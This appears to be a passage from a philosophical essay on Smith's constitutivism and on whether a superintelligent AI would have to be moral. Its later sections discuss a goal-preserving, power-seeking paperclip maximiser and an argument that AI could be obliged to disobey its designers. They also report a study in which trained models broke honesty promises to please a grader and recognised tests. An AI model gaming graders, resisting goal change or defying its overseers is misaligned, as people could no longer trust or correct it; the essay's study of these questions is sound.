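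Smith is not worried by the vagueness. He thinks we can use reflective equilibrium to make the two reasons more precise, as long as we start from the conclusions about agency rather than from the moral beliefs we feel sure of. Where reflection gives no answer, people can adopt social rules. This is a sensible way to live together, but different communities could adopt different rules, so reason itself would guarantee agreement only in the clearer cases.

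### Robustness and concern for everyone

*A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (Bukoski 2016) is the most detailed published criticism of the agency argument. One of Bukoski's objections is to the claim that a good agent must be robust, meaning able to go on being a good agent. A good missile doesn't preserve itself for as long as possible, because it does its job by blowing itself up, and Bukoski asks why a good agent should be different. He suspects that Smith chose this account of agency because it makes moral requirements easier to derive.

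Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources*, replies on Smith's behalf that a missile has to survive until it reaches its target, but agents have to last longer because their job has no end. You finish telling a joke when you reach the punch line, but spending time with friends has no point of completion. Lindeman thinks realising one's intrinsic desires has none either, since we never finish caring for our families or being good neighbours.

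This explains why robustness matters for agents like us, but Smith's conclusion covers all possible agents. A possible agent might want only to build a certain cathedral and not care what happens after that. It isn't clear that letting its capacities decay once the cathedral was finished would make it a worse agent. Lindeman could say that the standard applies to agents as a kind, whatever a particular agent wants, but then we need to know why the standard for that kind is so high.

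Bukoski also asks why ideal agents should care about everyone. In 2013 Smith compared other people to one's later self. He argued that I directly control only my present beliefs and desires and can affect my later ones only indirectly, as I affect other people's, so it would be arbitrary to care about my future agency but not theirs. Bukoski objects that my later self is me and other people are not. Unless Smith can say why this difference is irrelevant, he seems to be assuming the impartiality he wants to prove.

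Lindeman replies that Smith can rely on dependence instead. Any other agent might one day be able to help or hinder me, however unlikely that seems now. If I neglect or damage that agent's capacities, I may damage my own future agency. I could try to protect only the people I will need, but I can't know for certain who they are. Davis similarly suggests that agents who care only about those nearby have less secure capacities than agents who care about everyone.

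This looks more like an argument for insurance than for wanting others to flourish as agents for their own sake. It can also support the opposite conclusion, because someone I help may later use her capacities against me. Lindeman acknowledges in a note that Smith must explain why this possibility doesn't count.

Smith's later papers avoid part of the difficulty by emphasising what other people's desires do for me. But my goodwill protects other people from me, and I depend on theirs for my own protection. Suppose a selfish man lives among people who all want to help him and not to interfere. As long as he looks after his own future, his agency seems about as secure as theirs. Smith can reply that the man isn't an ideal agent, and that his neighbours aren't either, because they are vulnerable to him. That follows if ideal agents must have ideal company, so the reply depends heavily on this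 condition.

Smith infers the condition by comparing theories. He argues that we should prefer a theory on which ideal agents are more robust, provided that it is no less economical. Still, the condition would be a surprising standard for other kinds of thing. A burglar, for example, isn't better at burgling because the local police are kind to him. Agents may be special because they depend on one another so much, but it would be natural to call a capable agent among enemies unlucky rather than a worse agent. Smith also compares his theory only with a Humean one, and leaves for another occasion the task of showing that his is the best available.

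### Why care about being a good agent?

Bukoski also objects that Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. It can mean an excellent member of its kind, as a sharp knife is an excellent knife, or a fully rational version of ourselves whose advice we have reason to follow. Smith's argument about robustness concerns excellent agents, and Bukoski denies that we can infer from it what our fully rational selves would want.

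Lindeman tries to connect the two. Smith's fully rational agent has to be in a good position to judge what is desirable, and must not get the right answer by luck. Someone willing to interfere with his own ability to form true beliefs does not meet these conditions, so a fully rational agent must want not to interfere with it. This seems plausible, but it supports only a concern for one's own powers of judgement. Extending that concern to everyone's agency still requires the disputed argument about dependence.

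Since 2006, Enoch has pressed a related question about a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without whatever feature a constitutivist thinks essential to agency. As Ferrero (2009) presents the challenge, the shmagent accepts that it isn't an agent and asks why it should be one. Enoch argues in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails* (2020) that Smith's theory is open to this objection too.

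Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, replies that agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This seems right, since a couple who had no reason to become parents would still have reasons to feed their child. Smith's starting point also suggests that anyone who wonders whether to be an agent already is one.

The question is harder to dismiss if an agent asks it. The ill-wisher could admit that he is an agent and that he falls short of the standard for agents, but ask why this should bother him. A burglar who learns that he is bad at burgling has no reason to improve unless he has some reason to burgle. Smith replied in 2025 that reasons for action get their authority from the standard for agents, so the ill-wisher has no further source of reasons to appeal to. Lindeman agrees that Smith needs only to explain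 why everyone has certain reasons, not to show that everyone must care about the function of agency. In a draft that she quotes, Enoch says that if we feel the pull of the question, we should not be satisfied to hear that this is what "reason" means.

Smith could add that an ill-wisher who accepts the argument believes that an ideal version of himself would want him to leave other people alone, so it would be incoherent for him not to want this too. But the ill-wisher can reply that he accepts only that an excellent agent would want it. The ill-wisher can, without incoherence, go on wanting other people to suffer unless Smith can show that an excellent agent is also the adviser whose desires it is irrational for him to ignore.

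## Whether a superintelligent AI would have to be moral

The ill-wisher is imaginary, but people may one day build machines that raise the same question. A superintelligence, in the usual sense, is a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every area of thought. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't count on a superintelligence wanting to act morally, even if all fully rational agents would.

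### The orthogonality thesis and the moral-realist objection

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake). The standard example is an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. It might turn the whole planet, including us, into paperclips, and greater intelligence would only help it do so. Bostrom allows some minor exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that such a machine is likely, or that a kinder one would be easy to build.

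Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis. If beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, a machine could learn any number of facts and go on wanting paperclips. Bostrom cites a 1987 paper by Smith among recent defences of Hume's view. Smith can hold this view alongside his convergence hypothesis, which opponents of the thesis need, because he thinks both that beliefs and desires are separate states and that reason can require us to change our desires. He could accept that a very well-informed machine might want only paperclips, and still deny that it was fully rational. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh any motivation from moral beliefs.

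The main philosophical objection to the thesis has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Any agent that knew them would be moved to act on them.

If all three premises are true, and the motivation is strong enough, a superintelligence would act morally. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it holds. Philosophers disagree about its parts. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% did so for moral internalism, which supplies the third premise. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer may accept both than these figures suggest.

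Häggström takes the objection seriously because it would undermine his own reason for expecting a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal. Suppose the machine considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It can only compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. Changing its goal would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. Häggström admits that this argument is somewhat circular. It assumes that a superintelligence could have paperclips as a stable final goal, which the objector denies.

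Some realists support the objection with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday came he would mind the agony as much as anyone. It seems that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad pain is. If so, the realist argues, a sufficiently good reasoner would also see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. To take over the world, a machine would need to know a great deal of mathematics, which it couldn't learn just by observing physical objects, so the realist sees no reason why it would miss the moral truths.

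The inference from the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays to the paperclip maximiser is weaker than it looks, at least by Smith's 1994 standard. The man's desires are poorly unified, because he cares about his future pain in general but makes an exception that he can't justify. The paperclip maximiser has a single final goal with no exceptions, so its desires are about as unified as desires can be. A realist could say instead that the man fails to see that pain is bad on every day, and that the machine makes a similar mistake about value, but for Smith this reply would be circular.

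### Where Smith's analysis would enter

Smith's analysis suggests a shorter argument against orthogonality, although neither he nor Bostrom sets it out:

1. All possible fully rational agents would share certain moral desires.
2. A superintelligence would be fully rational.

On this version, the machine would want to act morally simply because it was fully rational, without first having to discover moral truths and respond to them.

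The non-convergence objection targets the first premise. If Hubin's well-wisher and ill-wisher could both be fully rational, a fully rational superintelligence could resemble either. Sarah McGrath's realism without convergence wouldn't help opponents of orthogonality either, because a machine that started with bad enough premises might never discover the moral truth.

Bostrom disputes the second premise. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Parfit's man could have all these skills even if his indifference to Tuesdays is irrational. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on, a superintelligence might lack some faculty that full rationality requires. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true even if Smith was right about convergence.

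Bostrom has a good reason for his choice of words, though it might seem like winning by definition. He wants to know what powerful machines might do, and a machine can be powerful without being rational in Smith's sense. Armstrong remarks in *General Purpose Intelligence* that it sounds plausible that all rational beings we design would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task. He also describes how someone might build a superintelligence with a bad goal. They could connect an oracle, a machine that accurately answers any question about the consequences of an action, to a much less intelligent machine whose goal is to produce paperclips. The second machine would query the oracle to find which of its options would produce the most paperclips, then take that option. Together, the two machines would pursue paperclips with superhuman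 skill. To deny that this is possible, we would have to say that nobody could build the oracle, or that it would stop making good predictions when someone used them for a bad purpose.

One could define superintelligence more broadly. Vincent Müller and M. Cannon, whom Häggström is answering, point out that a mind better than ours in every area of thought would also be better at ethics. Häggström replies that it could fully understand our ethical arguments without caring about them. If a machine had to have good final goals to count as superintelligent, every superintelligence would be moral. But we would then need another word for Armstrong's pair of machines, which would be just as dangerous.

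A paperclip maximiser doesn't automatically refute Smith either, because intelligence and full rationality are different. It is a counterexample to convergence only if it is fully rational in his sense, and a machine that was merely very good at making paperclips might not be. Still, it is hard to say which of Smith's conditions would force it to change its goal. Its desires are already unified, and Smith wrote in 2024 that the information he had in mind was only about means to ends. The example is as imaginary as Hubin's ill-wisher, so it adds little new evidence. Its one advantage is that a machine need not have any human feelings, whereas we may suspect that any human ill-wisher has some buried affection that an argument could appeal to.

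Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures the changes in an AI's final goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There might also be several possible endpoints, or the goal might never stop changing. Hubin's claim that one set of desires can have several "admissible successors" fits these other possibilities well, though he was writing about human deliberation. Häggström suggests that if there are several endpoints, designers would have to find out which are good and give the AI an initial goal that leads to one of them.

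### Knowing what is right without wanting to do it

Dung disputes the step from moral knowledge to moral motivation. For the sake of argument, he accepts a strong form of internalism, on which nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Strong internalists usually accept that there could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. They deny only that she really makes moral judgements when she uses moral words. In the same way, a superintelligence could tell us that killing is wrong and then turn us all into paperclips. Dung says it "is not comforting" that, if strong internalism is true, the superintelligence didn't sincerely judge that killing was wrong.

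A realist might answer that a machine unable to make moral judgements must lack moral knowledge, and so can't be superintelligent. But on the internalist's account, the machine may lack only the motivation. It could still predict which acts people would call wrong, explain why, and find inconsistencies in their moral views.

Smith's internalism is weaker than the version Dung accepts, because it makes an exception for people who are practically irrational. On Smith's analysis, the machine could therefore make a sincere moral judgement, believing that a fully rational version of itself would want to spare us, and still not want to spare us. It would then be irrational. Dung notes that restricted versions of internalism give the objector's argument even less support, since a superintelligence might not meet the restriction. With Smith's version, the objector must also assume that the machine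 is practically rational, which Bostrom has already questioned.

It is unclear whether irrationality of this kind would make the machine less capable. Smith's human examples are depression and weakness of will, which usually interfere with people's plans. Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, the usual ways of making a machine intelligent might also tend to make it moral. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton doesn't claim that there is no other way to build a superintelligence. The machine's irrationality might also consist only in a mismatch between one moral belief and its final goal, and it isn't obvious why this would make it worse at physics or at running a factory.

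Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful in *Against Coercion*. She thinks that if there are moral truths of the same kind as mathematical truths, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI systems will come to agree about them. But she holds that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, because a free agent can choose to do wrong. She also argues that an AI would be morally obliged to disobey its designers if it discovered that their values were mistaken, so an AI that did act on moral truth might not be obedient.

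### A worse agent that might dominate others

Smith's later theory gives a different result, although its application to AI is an inference, not Smith's own claim. On this theory, an ideal agent wants to help other agents and not to interfere with them. A paperclip maximiser wants neither of these things for its own sake, so it isn't ideal, but it is still an agent. Smith's ranking of agents from best to worst includes great white sharks and perhaps some insects, since they too act on desires and simple beliefs about how to satisfy them.

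If the machine could understand what a reason was, it would also have a reason not to turn people into paperclips, whatever it wanted, though that reason might not affect what it did. Smith's theory would give us a reason not to interfere with the machine, too, but not when it planned to interfere with others. We could therefore try to stop it from turning people into paperclips.

A superintelligence is a hard case for Smith's claim that agents without the two desires are fragile. He argues that a dominant agent might easily have been less powerful, which is convincing for a human tyrant, who grows old and depends on his guards. But a superintelligence could copy itself, and its advantage over us might be so large that only very different circumstances would remove that advantage.

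The machine also wouldn't need to value its future agency as an end in itself. Bostrom argues that almost any agent with a long-term goal has an instrumental reason to survive and to keep that goal, because it will achieve more if it is still pursuing it. A paperclip maximiser would therefore make sure that it kept wanting the same thing, unlike the young man who traps his older self on a farm because he doesn't care what he will want later.

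Smith could reply that even this machine might meet something stronger. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the machine's code and wants to preserve ecosystems. It threatens to smash the machine and destroy any paperclips it finds unless the machine adopts that goal, and promises to make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine does the calculation and rewrites its own goal. This illustrates Smith's point quite well, because the machine would have been more secure if the other AI had wanted not to interfere. But the machine's own desire not to interfere with others would not have protected it. It needed the stronger AI to be kind, or it needed to be stronger itself, and a paperclip maximiser that foresaw this might decide to get stronger as fast as possible.

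If a superintelligence had both of Smith's desires, and they were strong enough, we would have much less to fear from it. Under some other moral theories, even a perfectly moral superintelligence could be dangerous. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if we ought simply to maximise pleasure, such a superintelligence might convert all the matter it could reach, including our brains, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently.

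### What trained models can show

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on decisions that robots and AIs face in science fiction, reports that the model understood ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario, and suggests that this challenges the orthogonality thesis. But a model can understand what people want without having the same goals, as Dung's professor illustrates. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. They may not be separate in the machines we are likely to build, but the orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible.

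Dung thinks current methods give some support to orthogonality. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to do whatever earns it the most reward, and designers can choose almost any reward. Some systems that played video games became very good at collecting points by moving in circles, which their designers did not intend. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the general abilities of a superintelligence.

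In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of training changes a language model. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the automated grader, which scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. Others learned the reverse. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

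In this test, further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This makes agreement between models hard to interpret. If the best models from several companies all gave the same answers to moral questions, they might share moral values, or only a belief about which answers earn rewards. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that recognised a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

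Even if we could rule this out and found that models' values became more alike as the models became more capable, it wouldn't follow that all fully rational agents would agree. The models would have learned from much of the same human writing, and companies would have rewarded them for similar behaviour. These shared causes could explain the agreement, as with Enoch's people who all pick the same number, so we couldn't infer that possible agents without those causes would agree too.

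Disagreement between models wouldn't refute Smith either. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, but trained models do, and their preferences may not be coherent. Højmark and colleagues' experiment even works by giving models false beliefs. In principle, a single fully rational AI that didn't share the moral desires of other fully rational agents would refute the convergence hypothesis. But we would first have to establish that it was fully rational, which is difficult, as it was with Shinger and Shcanlon, because Smith and his critics disagree about what full rationality requires.

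An AI might contribute more to this dispute by finding an argument than by serving as an example. Sekatskaya compares moral truths to theorems, which humans and machines can prove equally well. If there is an argument that would give any rational person who wishes others ill a reason to change their mind, an AI might be the first to find it. We could then check the argument regardless of the AI's desires.
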